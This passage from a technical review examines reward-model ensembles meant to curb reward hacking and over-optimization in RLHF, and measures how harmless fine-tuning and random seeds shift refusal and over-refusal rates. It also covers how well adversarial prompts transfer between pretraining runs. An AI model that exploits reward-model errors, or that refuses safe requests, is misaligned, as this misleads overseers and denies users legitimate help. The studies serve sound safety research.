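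The advantage of adapters over heads is uncertain. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions, the policy trained with adapters scored 4.35 ± 0.12 and the one trained with heads 4.20 ± 0.10, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also found that subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean worked about as well as using the mean alone. They cite a later study by Ahmed and colleagues in which separate heads on a shared network performed similarly to a full ensemble.

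Adapters alone did not work well because the underlying model had never learned to predict rewards. So the team first trained the whole network with several heads on one set of comparisons, then trained the adapters on another. The ensemble members therefore share both a pretraining run and the first stage of reward training.

### Making adapters differ

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that adapters with different random starting values were not different enough. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the adapters' disagreement rose quickly until the KL divergence reached about 50. Beyond that, their disagreement was of little use for distinguishing good responses from over-optimized ones.

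Their remedy acts on the weights. Adapter $n$ changes a weight matrix $W$ to $W+B_nA_n$, where $A_n$ has only a few rows. These rows determine which directions of the input the adapter reads. Zhai and colleagues stack the matrices $A_1,\dots,A_N$ into one tall matrix $\mathbf{A}$ and reward the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert\mathbf{A}\rVert_*}{\lVert\mathbf{A}\rVert_F}$$

The numerator, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the matrix's singular values. The denominator, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose two adapters each have a single row of length 1. If the rows are identical, the singular values are $\sqrt2$ and 0, and the ratio is 1. If they are perpendicular, both singular values are 1 and the ratio is $2/\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The extra term therefore pushes the adapters to respond to different directions in their input.

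With this term, disagreement rose more gradually as the policy moved, which made it more useful as a warning. The term had little effect on accuracy. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, five ordinary adapters on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters reached 71.0%, five diverse ones reached 72.0%, and one fully fine-tuned reward model reached 68.5%. On TL;DR, with a much smaller base model, both sets of adapters reached 69.7% and the single model reached 69.4%.

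The team then trained policies on TL;DR with four seeds, using a 6-billion-parameter gold model that had also relabelled the preference data. Optimizing the average score of the diverse ensemble still led to significant over-optimization, but subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation across members eliminated it. Because this comparison changes only the penalty, it is good evidence that the penalty works. The evidence that adapters can replace a full ensemble is weaker, because Zhai and colleagues compared their whole method with a single reward model and not with five fully fine-tuned ones. On the helpfulness task, the gold model had seen more data than the reward model but had only 3 billion parameters to the reward model's 7 billion, which makes it a questionable standard.

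The disagreement is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, adapters that use different directions of a network's input can still make the same mistake, because many of those directions carry overlapping information. Second, the training loss, as Zhai and colleagues write it, applies to the average of the members' scores, so the data constrain only that average. Raising one member's score for a response by 5 points and lowering another's by 5 would leave the loss unchanged. Some of the measured disagreement may therefore come from the lack of constraint on individual scores and from the added diversity term, rather than from a shortage of data.

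### Averaging weights instead of scores

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tuned several reward models, averaged their weights and used the result as a single reward model. Training takes as much compute as for an ensemble, but scoring takes no more than with one model.

A short calculation shows why this can resemble an ensemble. Write $w_j$ for the weights of model $j$, $\bar w$ for their average and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the score at $\bar w$. Expanding each model's score around $\bar w$ and averaging gives

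$$\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}r_{w_j}(x,y)\;\approx\;r_{\bar w}(x,y)+\frac{1}{2J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(w_j-\bar w)^{\top}H\,(w_j-\bar w)$$

The first-order terms cancel. If the fine-tuned models lie close together, the last term is small, and the averaged model gives nearly the same score as the mean of the ensemble.

The approximation fails for models from different pretraining runs. For example, two small networks can both compute $u-v$, where $u$ and $v$ are positive features of a response. In the first, hidden unit 1 reads $u$ and has output weight +1, while unit 2 reads $v$ and has output weight −1. In the second, the two units are swapped. Averaging the networks' weights gives both units an output weight of 0, so the averaged network scores every response 0. Models fine-tuned from one base usually avoid this problem because they inherit the same arrangement of units. *WARM* relies on the observation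 that fine-tuned weights can be linearly interpolated without losing performance when the models share the same pretraining.

Weight averaging therefore rules out the pretrain ensemble. It also produces a single score, so the developer cannot measure disagreement or penalize it. Ramé and colleagues report that, on a summarization task, a policy trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained on a single reward model.

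*WARM* soon became a baseline for other methods. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) gets its diversity from one training run. It uses a mixture of experts, a network in which a feed-forward layer has several versions, called experts, and a router sends each token to some of them. Fu and Xue make eight copies of a layer from a supervised fine-tuned model. One copy, the shared expert, processes every token and has a fixed weight of 0.75. The router chooses two, four or six of the other seven, and the chosen experts split the remaining 0.25. The experts start out identical and become different because they see different tokens. After training, Fu and Xue merge them into one ordinary layer by taking a weighted average of their parameters.

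Fu and Xue learn the weights for this average from 1,000 comparisons, but the weights can hardly differ from one another. Training lasts at most 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. If it uses Adam, as the other training stages do, the number that sets each expert's weight can move by only about 0.02, so one routed expert's weight can exceed another's by at most about 4%.

Using TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, Fu and Xue compared their method with ensembles of four reward models trained from different seeds, and with a weight average of three reward models trained at different learning rates. During reinforcement learning, their versions with four or six active experts generally had higher gold scores than all of these, although the scores still fell after peaking. The result was sensitive to the shared expert's weight. When that weight was 0.1, the reward model's score rose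 late in training while the gold score fell.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The gold model, a Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may miss errors they share. Some of the single reward models were also surprisingly bad, so improving on them proves little. On 500 harmlessness comparisons, the one built on Qwen2.5-0.5B chose the preferred response only 38.6% of the time, five standard errors below chance. The gains over ensembles were smaller. On helpfulness, the best version reached 57.6%, against 55.0% for the mean of four seeds, a difference of about one standard error on a test of this size.

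### What a shared base costs

In each of these ensembles, the members share one pretrained model, and the mixture of experts also uses a single run. Zhang and colleagues, Zhai and colleagues, and Fu and Xue do not compare their methods with a pretrain ensemble, so their results can't show how much sharing a pretrained model hurts. The T5 trial by Eisenstein and colleagues gives a rough idea, because it combined a finetune ensemble with an uncertainty penalty.

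The clearest case is the smallest reward model on Helpfulness at a KL weight of 0.025. Subtracting one standard deviation from the finetune ensemble's mean raised the policy's average T5-XXL score only from 0.04 to 0.24, while a pretrain ensemble reached 1.22 without a penalty. At the XL size, where there was less hacking to prevent, the same penalty slightly lowered the finetune ensemble's score, from 2.48 to 2.40. These results cover one model family and one form of penalty, but they suggest that new pretraining seeds can correct errors that a penalty on a finetune ensemble barely reduces.

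Methods that take less compute, such as weight averaging, can be combined with ensembles that span different pretraining runs. A developer with two separately pretrained base models could train several reward models from each, average the weights within each group, and then average the scores of the two resulting models. Running this would take only twice the compute of a single reward model, and the final score would reflect differences between the two pretraining runs.

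### A KL penalty that depends on variance

The penalties so far change the reward. Banerjee and colleagues instead change the KL term, which normally charges the same price for moving towards any response. Let $\bar r$ be the average score of the ensemble, $\sigma^2$ the variance of its members' scores and $\pi_0$ the starting policy. Their objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\bar r(x,y)-\lambda\,\sigma^2(x,y)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

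The idea is that a policy should be able to move freely towards responses with a reliable score and only slowly towards the rest.

The weighted term differs from an ordinary KL divergence in one important way: it can be negative. Suppose that two responses each start with a probability of 50% and have variances of 1 and 100. Moving to 60% and 40% gives

$$0.6\times1\times\log1.2+0.4\times100\times\log0.8\approx-8.8$$

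The policy therefore gets a bonus for making the uncertain response less likely, even if both responses have the same score. This is a stronger form of pessimism than only penalizing the policy for moving.

Banerjee and colleagues give the optimal policy as proportional to $\pi_0\exp(\bar r/\lambda\sigma^2)$ and compare it to the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to weigh returns against risk. That formula can't be exact. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt doesn't change which policy is best, but it changes this expression whenever the variances differ. Solving the problem with the condition that probabilities sum to one gives

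$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_0(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{\bar r(x,y)-\nu(x)}{\lambda\sigma^2(x,y)}-1\right)$$

where $\nu(x)$ is the number that makes the sum come out right. What matters is how far a score lies above or below this level, relative to its variance.

Banerjee and colleagues' main illustration is a bandit problem, in which a policy chooses among three options with unknown rewards. The worst option also has the noisiest estimate, so it often looks like the best. They drew 1,000 sets of estimates, optimized a policy for each and compared its true average reward with that of choosing at random. The policy's chance of doing worse than random choice was 39% without variance information and 0.15% with it.

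A simple calculation gives similar numbers. Suppose three options have true rewards of 1, 1.5 and 2, and the estimates of those rewards have standard deviations of 3, 0.12 and 0.12. The ordinary method changes each option's probability in proportion to $\hat r_i-m$, where $\hat r_i$ is the option's estimated reward and $m$ is the average estimate. The variance-aware method, in a version that limits the squared changes in probability, uses $(\hat r_i-m)/\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i$ is the estimate's standard deviation and $m$ is now the average weighted by $1/\sigma_i^2$. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance of ending up worse than at the start is 37% with the ordinary method and 0.16% with the variance-aware method.

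Both calculations assume that each estimate is centred on the true reward and that errors on different options are independent. Suppose instead that the ensemble members share an error, so that each overrates the worst option by 1.5 points, and that all three estimates have a standard deviation of 0.12. The variance then does not reveal the error, the two methods become identical, and the chance of ending up worse than at the start is 99.8%. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026), which tests a related method in grid worlds and simulated robots, explicitly assumes that the expected error is bounded by a function that increases with measured uncertainty.

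A reward model's errors on different responses are also not independent. If it gives too much weight to length, it overrates every long response. When several heads share a network, each head's errors on two responses are correlated whenever the responses have similar features, and a policy in training produces many similar responses.

### Eighty policies for each method

Banerjee and colleagues tested the method with an unusually large number of runs. They used the average score of their ten Gemma heads to train 80 GPT-2 policies with ordinary reinforcement learning and another 80 with the variance-weighted penalty. They treated the score from a larger reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, as the true reward.

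The method reduced the variance between policies from 0.076 to 0.012, but the two groups' average rewards, 0.31 and 0.34, were statistically indistinguishable. The share of policies that did worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%. If the rewards are normally distributed, the narrower spread explains practically all of this drop, since both percentages then imply a starting model with a reward of about 0.16.

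The reason is less clear. In the theory, the luck comes from the reward estimates, but all 160 policies in this experiment learned from the same ten heads, so the spread came from the randomness of reinforcement learning. The weighted penalty was also larger overall. The ordinary method multiplied the log ratio by 1, and the new one by the heads' variance, which was typically above 3 on RewardBench. A stronger penalty keeps policies closer to the starting model, which can reduce their spread by itself. Ruling this out would require a third group with a constant penalty weight equal to the average variance.

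The true reward has known faults as well. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of responses in which one has a deliberate flaw but otherwise resembles the better one. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM scored the better response higher in 72% of pairs overall, but in only 40% of those where the flawed response had appropriate caveats removed. A policy that learned to sound too certain could therefore look like an improvement.

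In six further experiments, language models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced the reward models. Each gave an interval for how people might rate the aesthetic value of a text. The training reward was a random number from that interval, and the true reward was its midpoint. This design centres the errors on the true reward, so the experiments can't test the assumption that they are centred there. The share of policies worse than the starting model fell in all six experiments, but by only 5 to 7 percentage points in three of them. With 80 policies per group, a standard one-sided test gives p-values of about 0.19 to 0.24 for those three, whereas Banerjee and colleagues report values below 0.05.

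### Conservative training before optimization

A developer can also be cautious earlier, by keeping the policy close to a reference model before optimizing it against a reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this can backfire. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by direct preference optimization, which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. They set its coefficient $\beta$ to 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38; a higher value keeps the policy closer to the reference model. They then optimized each policy against three smaller Qwen3 reward models, which shared a base and were trained on different random samples of the data, and measured accuracy on GSM8K.

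Their measure of damage starts from the gap

$$G(t)=\frac{R(t)}{|R(0)|+\epsilon}-\frac{T(t)}{|T(0)|+\epsilon}$$

where $R(t)$ is the ensemble's average score after $t$ steps, $T(t)$ is the accuracy and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Adding up the positive values of this gap over training gave 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, so the most conservative policy appeared to suffer most.

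The evidence for this is weak. Sahoo and colleagues report no repeated seeds, although they recommend at least three. Three values would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, so the ordering cannot support the reported p-value below 0.05. The penalty during the later optimization also increased with $\beta$, so the earlier training alone may not explain the result.

The ordering may be an artefact of the measure. The gap was mostly negative, and for the least conservative policy it fell as low as −3 million. The formula gives about that value if measured accuracy was zero at the start and 36% later, because $\epsilon$ is about 0.0000001. If a policy starts at zero, any later correct answer makes the gap hugely negative, and the total counts negative gaps as no damage. The least conservative policy could therefore have a low total however much it exploited the reward models.

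The proposed mechanism has problems too. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservative training makes a policy's responses less varied, which leads it into regions where the reward models disagree. Disagreement rose with $\beta$, from 1.80 to 2.09. But the three policies had almost the same entropy (a measure of how varied their outputs are), at 0.81 to 0.82, and the most conservative policy became slightly more varied during optimization. The paper's proof is meant to show that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises, but it derives the opposite. It is still reasonable to ask whether conservative training in one stage makes the next more vulnerable. Answering that would take several seeds for each value of $\beta$, with the later penalty held fixed.

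## Refusals after repeated fine-tuning

A language model that refuses most harmful requests often becomes more compliant after further training on harmless data, such as ordinary questions with helpful answers. Most studies of this effect trained one model per condition, so they can't show whether another seed would have given the same result. Fraser and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with five seeds and found that compliance increased consistently in the two open models they tested, though the amount varied between seeds.

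### Five seeds for each model and data set

The team started from Llama-3.2-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B-v0.3, which has 7 billion. They used two public sets of instructions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, taking 14,624 examples from each and leaving out any questions about safety. They fine-tuned each model on each data set with five random seeds, using LoRA for five epochs, or passes through the data. They saved a checkpoint after every epoch, which gave 100 fine-tuned checkpoints.

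The team tested them on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests with ten in each of 44 categories, from insults to unqualified medical advice. A judge model classified each response by whether it gave substantial help with the request. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that received such help.

Fine-tuning raised this score substantially for both models and both data sets, and more epochs either raised it further or left it at the higher level. The score also depended on the seed. The gap was widest for Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Any one of these runs could have shown a developer that the training made the model more compliant, but one run would not be enough to compare two protective methods whose true effects differ by five percentage points.

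Fraser and colleagues describe both starting models as instruction-tuned, but the names and links in their paper belong to the pretrained versions, which Meta and Mistral publish separately. If they used those versions, some of the increase may have come from the models getting better at following instructions of any kind, because a model that rambles in response to a harmful request gives little help even if it never refuses. This would not affect the comparison between seeds.

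The direction of the effect was different for GPT-4o-mini, a closed model that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune. Five runs on Alpaca with different seeds produced models that were on average less harmful than the original, again with large variation between runs. OpenAI's training log showed a check against its usage policies, and Fraser and colleagues suspect that the company adds safety measures during or after fine-tuning. A run on Alpaca cost \$17.42 and one on Dolly \$37.95, so the team used several seeds only for Alpaca.

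A compliance score also does not measure how harmful each answer is. Fraser and colleagues measured the toxicity of answers to requests for hate speech. Fine-tuning on Dolly raised both the average and the maximum toxicity of Mistral's answers. Llama's average toxicity changed much less, even though it complied with more requests. GPT-4o-mini refused more often after fine-tuning, but some of its remaining answers were abusive in ways the team had not seen from the original model.

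### Testing the same model again

Part of the variation between runs comes from the test itself. When Fraser and colleagues repeated the benchmark on unchanged models at temperature 0.7, the scores varied, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the starting ones. In one case, a Llama model rebuked the user for requesting an attack on Asian students, then wrote a xenophobic message when given the same request again.

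This noise makes the gap between 0.73 and 0.82 harder to interpret, because the team discusses it as a result at temperature 0.7, where training seeds and decoding seeds both have an effect. If the training seed had no effect and each of the five models had about a 77% chance of complying with any given request, a nine-point gap would occur about 1% of the time. But this was the widest of 20 gaps, one for each combination of model, data set and epoch, and the chance that at least one of them would be this wide is about 20%.

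That calculation probably overstates the noise, because a real model responds to many requests the same way every time, so its overall score varies less than if every response were random. The training seed therefore probably contributed to the gap, but the most extreme of 20 results is a poor guide to how much the seed usually matters.

Temperature can also change the average score. The fine-tuned Llama models always had a higher average score at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped considerably, so a team with only one run might have found the opposite. Temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral models.

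### Decoding seeds and individual refusals

Larsen studied decoding seeds, without any retraining, in four instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The prompts were plain harmful requests from the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks, and the judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Larsen counts a prompt as flipping if its responses don't all receive the same label (refusal, partial help or compliance). The table shows the share of prompts that flipped across five seeds at each temperature and across all 20 attempts.

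| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Each row describes a single set of weights, so none of this variation comes from training.

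The definition of a flip is broad. One partial answer among 19 refusals counts as a flip, just as an even split between refusal and compliance does. Prompts are also more likely to flip when there are more attempts. If each response has a 5% chance of getting an unusual label, a prompt has a 23% chance of flipping over five attempts and a 64% chance over twenty. Larsen therefore also reports a stricter measure, which counts a prompt as unstable only if no label applied to at least 16 of its 20 responses. By this measure, 6.7% to 12.0% of prompts were unstable, depending on the model.

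Many flips involve partial help. Across the four models, an average of 24.9% of prompts flipped when responses were labelled as compliance, partial help or refusal. The figure drops to 17.8% if partial help counts as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. Fewer than half of the flips therefore involve full compliance. The rest are between partial help and refusal, and their practical importance depends on how harmful the partial answers are.

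The judge also adds some variation. When Larsen replaced Claude with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the share of prompts that flipped for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 27% to 32%. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave the same response five times to 154 of the prompts, but Claude labelled the identical responses inconsistently for 9 of them. Nine is the minimum number of prompts affected, because Claude may also be inconsistent about responses that differ slightly.

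Flips were most common on requests whose harmfulness is debatable. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that, for Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 copyright-related requests were unstable by the stricter measure, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A benchmark with many copyright requests will therefore make a model look less stable than a benchmark without them.

For the same Llama model, a single response matched the most common label across all 20 attempts for 92.5% of prompts. When Larsen compared only responses at the same temperature, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Over hundreds of prompts, many of these deviations cancel out, so a model's average refusal rate is steadier than its response to any one request. Comparing two models prompt by prompt requires several responses from each, because differences due to decoding could otherwise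 look like differences between the models.

### Training on the model's own answers

Fraser and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning itself reduces safety, regardless of what the new data contain. They kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones that Llama-3.2-1B had generated. They then fine-tuned the model on these answers with five seeds per data set and tested it at temperature 0.7.

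Harmfulness was much lower than after training on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer than the starting model after one epoch, although it became slightly less safe with more training. LoRA and the rest of the procedure were the same, so they can't explain most of the original increase in harmfulness. The team concludes that the new content or format of the answers matters most.

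The experiment doesn't separate the content of the answers from how far the weights move, because a model has little to learn from its own responses. If responses $y$ come from the model's own distribution $\pi$, the average gradient of their log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

At the start of training, a model's own answers therefore don't push its weights in any consistent direction. This holds exactly only for an unlimited number of responses sampled at temperature 1, but training on a limited number should still change the model less than training on unfamiliar answers. A stricter test would compare the effects of training on new and self-generated answers after the weights had moved equally far.

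### Repeated runs in other studies

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) gives the clearest figures on how much results vary between seeds. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. They ran this sequence with three seeds and tested the final models on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench.

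They also used 250 prompts from XSTest and 500 difficult ones from OR-Bench to measure over-refusal, which is how often a model refuses safe requests that merely look harmful. In a second version of the training, they mixed in 500 safety examples, 350 showing refusals of harmful requests and 150 showing helpful answers to safe ones. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the three seeds.

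| Model and training | Complied with harmful requests | Refused safe requests, XSTest | Refused safe requests, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral, three tasks | 75.3 ± 1.3% | 2.9 ± 0.5% | 5.9 ± 1.3% |
| Mistral, with safety examples | 1.1 ± 1.0% | 27.5 ± 2.0% | 67.7 ± 3.8% |
| Llama, before | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama, three tasks | 41.0 ± 2.5% | 2.9 ± 0.5% | 10.9 ± 1.9% |
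| Llama, with safety examples | 1.5 ± 0.6% | 26.5 ± 1.6% | 83.8 ± 4.7% |

Training on the three tasks raised harmful compliance by 23 percentage points for Mistral and 35 for Llama. Both increases are many times the standard deviation between seeds, so the direction is hardly in doubt for this sequence of tasks. Over-refusal also fell, which suggests that the models became more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests.

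Task order affected compliance more than the seed did. With one seed and all six orders, final compliance ranged from 57.9% to 76.2% for Mistral and from 19.6% to 52.1% for Llama. The standard deviations between orders were 7.4 and 12.2 points, roughly five times those between seeds. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but assuming normally distributed results, ratios this large would each occur only about 3% or 4% of the time if order added nothing to the variation between seeds. Compliance was highest when science questions came last.

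In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found even larger increases after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless Alpaca examples. When they updated all the weights, harmful compliance rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. These are averages over two seeds, and the results don't include the difference between the seeds.

The paper gives some indication of the spread, because it reports two figures for what appears to be the same experiment, fine-tuning each of three versions of Llama on 100 random Alpaca examples. The pairs are 75.4% and 76.2%, 85.7% and 83.0%, and 59.6% and 63.4%. If the figures in each pair come from separate runs or different random examples, the results vary by up to about four points. That is small compared with the overall effect, but large enough to matter when comparing the three versions.

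The same experiments show that harmless fine-tuning doesn't always reduce safety. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, 100 examples lowered harmful compliance from 6.2% to 2.4% for Llama and from 7.3% to 4.5% for Qwen. With 5,000 examples, it rose to 44.8% for Llama and 9.1% for Qwen. Whether fine-tuning raises or lowers harmful compliance can therefore depend on the training method and the amount of data, even if the direction is the same for every seed under one recipe.

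The measured effect of fine-tuning can also depend on the test. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. Averaged over several LoRA settings, the model was much less harmful than before on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on another benchmark, BeaverTails-Intent. Harmfulness also generally fell as training continued, whereas it rose or stayed level in the experiments by Fraser and colleagues.

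*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a check on Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model, with three seeds for each of three languages. Compliance on SORRY-Bench changed significantly in all the fine-tuned models, even with more conservative LoRA settings. The researchers chose this model because its safety changed the most in their main experiments, so the check is weak evidence of how often other models would change.

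### Over-refusal and the limits of average rates

Over-refusal may be more sensitive to the seed than harmful compliance when the training data include refusals. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed in safety examples, the standard deviation of over-refusal across seeds on OR-Bench was 3.8 points for Mistral and 4.7 for Llama, compared with 1.0 and 0.6 for harmful compliance. Some of this difference is unavoidable because a compliance rate near zero has little room to vary. Without the safety examples, over-refusal on OR-Bench varied no more between seeds than harmful compliance did.

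López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, saw a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering other political questions. In a check with two seeds, results differed between seeds by up to 8.0 percentage points for over-refusal on XSTest and 2.3 points for unsafe responses. This matters for their comparisons between training sets, which used one seed. In one comparison, over-refusal fell from 15.2% to 5.2% when they replaced another source's answers to harmless prompts with the model's own. That 10-point drop is only slightly larger than the 8-point difference between seeds, although the seed may matter less in this comparison than in the one that produced the 8-point difference.

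Two Mistral models that each comply with 75% of HarmBench requests could disagree on up to half of them. Both Fraser and colleagues and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compare seeds only by overall rates, so their results don't show how similar the models are in which requests they refuse. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado have released individual responses and the judges' labels, so it should be possible to compare refusals prompt by prompt wherever the release covers all three seeds. That comparison would leave out the effect of the pretraining run, which Chang and colleagues studied by repeating the pretraining.

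## Refusals after repeated pretraining

Chang and colleagues compared two models that were pretrained separately on the same data and then given the same safety training. The models failed on noticeably different prompts, and the difference was almost as large as if the data had changed too.

### One hundred and fifty models

The team avoided most of the cost of pretraining by using DataDecide, a public collection of base models from the research institute Ai2. It covers 25 data recipes, each of which is a text corpus with its own sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. For each recipe, DataDecide has three models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens, that differ only in pretraining seed.

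Chang and colleagues turned every base model into an assistant in the same way. They fine-tuned it on 866,138 examples, including examples of refusing harmful requests, and then applied direct preference optimization with 378,301 comparisons. They did this with two fine-tuning seeds for each base model, which gave 150 assistants.

Each assistant wrote 20 responses at temperature 1 to each of 3,212 adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. The judge model WildGuard labelled each coherent response as a refusal or not. An assistant's refusal profile is its share of non-refusals on each prompt.

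### Correcting for sampling noise

The decoding noise that Larsen measured also affects these profiles, even with 20 responses per prompt. If a model refuses a prompt half the time, its measured rate has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, which lowers the correlation even between two identical models.

Chang and colleagues used a correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904. Treat each measured rate as the true rate plus independent noise. The noise doesn't change the expected covariance between two models' profiles, but it increases the variance of each. If $\rho_a$ is the share of the variance in model $a$'s measured rates that comes from real differences between prompts, then

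$$r_{\text{measured}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}$$

so dividing the measured correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}$ recovers the true one.

To estimate $\rho$ for one model, the team calculated one profile from its odd-numbered responses and another from its even-numbered ones. The correlation $h$ between them describes profiles based on ten responses. The Spearman-Brown formula converts it to twenty:

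$$\rho=\frac{2h}{1+h}$$

For example, $h=0.896$ gives $\rho=0.945$, a typical value for these assistants. On the data recipe the team studied most closely, the measured correlation was 0.930 between assistants with the same base model and 0.767 between assistants from different pretraining runs. Dividing by 0.945 gives about 0.984 and 0.812. Sampling noise therefore accounts for most of the disagreement between assistants with the same base model, but only a small part of the disagreement between those from different runs.

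The team could also test this correction because they had trained twelve of the assistants again from the same base models and fine-tuning seeds, changing only how the software divided the work among GPUs. The two versions of each assistant should have nearly identical profiles. Their measured correlation averaged 0.945, and the corrected correlation was 0.9999.

### Which prompts a model fails on

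The table shows how similar two assistants are, depending on what they have in common. The last two columns compare them on the prompts where the first assistant fails most. One gives the second assistant's failure rate on the first's worst tenth of prompts, as a percentage of the first's rate on those prompts. The other gives the share of prompts on which the second assistant fails at least 90% of the time, out of those on which the first does.

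| What the two assistants share | Corrected correlation | Relative failure rate on the worst tenth | Failures at least nine times in ten that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.984 | 99.4% | 75.0% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 93.1% | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% | 58.7% |

A new fine-tuning seed hardly changes the refusal profile. A new pretraining run lowers the correlation between profiles by 0.173 (95% confidence interval 0.167 to 0.179), and changing the data as well lowers it by another 0.032. The correlations fell in the same order for all 25 data recipes, and a new pretraining run always lowered the correlation by at least 0.145. Reward models also agree more when they come from the same pretraining run.

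Part of the 0.811 correlation arises because some prompts defeat almost every model and others almost none. Of the prompts, 1,212 combine one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 disguises, which let the team estimate how well each disguise works on each assistant and how readily each assistant refuses each request, and then subtract both effects. Sharing a base model raised the correlation by 0.210 before the subtraction and by 0.525 after it.

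An evaluator looking for prompts that defeat a new run can start with the ones that worked on the old run, because the new run fails on them only about 7% less often. To learn which disguise works best, though, the evaluator needs to test the new run. The best disguise on one assistant was also the best on a second in 67% of pairs with the same base model, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data.

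An assistant's profile is distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. For each of the 75 base models, the team compared the profile of the assistant from one fine-tuning seed with those of the 75 assistants from the other seed, and the most similar profile always came from the same base model. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, the match was still correct 98% of the time on average. Identifying the data recipe of a base model that the matching procedure had not seen was much harder. It succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts, compared with about two expected from guessing. The data affect which prompts a model fails on, but less than the pretraining run does.

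### How often a model fails

Chang and colleagues also analysed each assistant's average failure rate and divided the variance between assistants into three parts.

We can divide the profiles similarly if we assume that each is a sum of independent parts: one common to all assistants, one due to the data, one due to the pretraining run and one due to the fine-tuning seed. If all profiles have the same variance, the correlations in the table above give each part's share of that variance. The common part accounts for 0.779, the data for 0.032, the pretraining run for 0.173 and the fine-tuning seed for 0.016. The next table leaves out the common part and compares the other three with the published shares for the average rate.

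| Source of the difference | Which prompts (calculated) | How often (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 14% | 49% (12–70%) |
| Pretraining run on the same data | 78% | 32% (16–59%) |
| Fine-tuning seed | 7% | 19% (11–37%) |

The data therefore matter much more for how often a model fails than for which prompts it fails on. This is probably because averaging over thousands of prompts cancels many differences that affect individual prompts in opposite directions. The average then reflects a general tendency to refuse, which the data may raise or lower across most prompts.

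The intervals for the average rate are wide enough that the pretraining run could matter more than the data here too. Either way, the run matters enough that a comparison of two data recipes can rank them in the wrong order if it uses only one model from each. The assistants' averages were also fairly close together, ranging from 21% to 36% after a correction for the judge's errors.

### Repeating the same seed

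The team pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed to test whether the seed determines the profile. Both reruns had exactly the same starting weights and data order as the original, but ran on different hardware and software.

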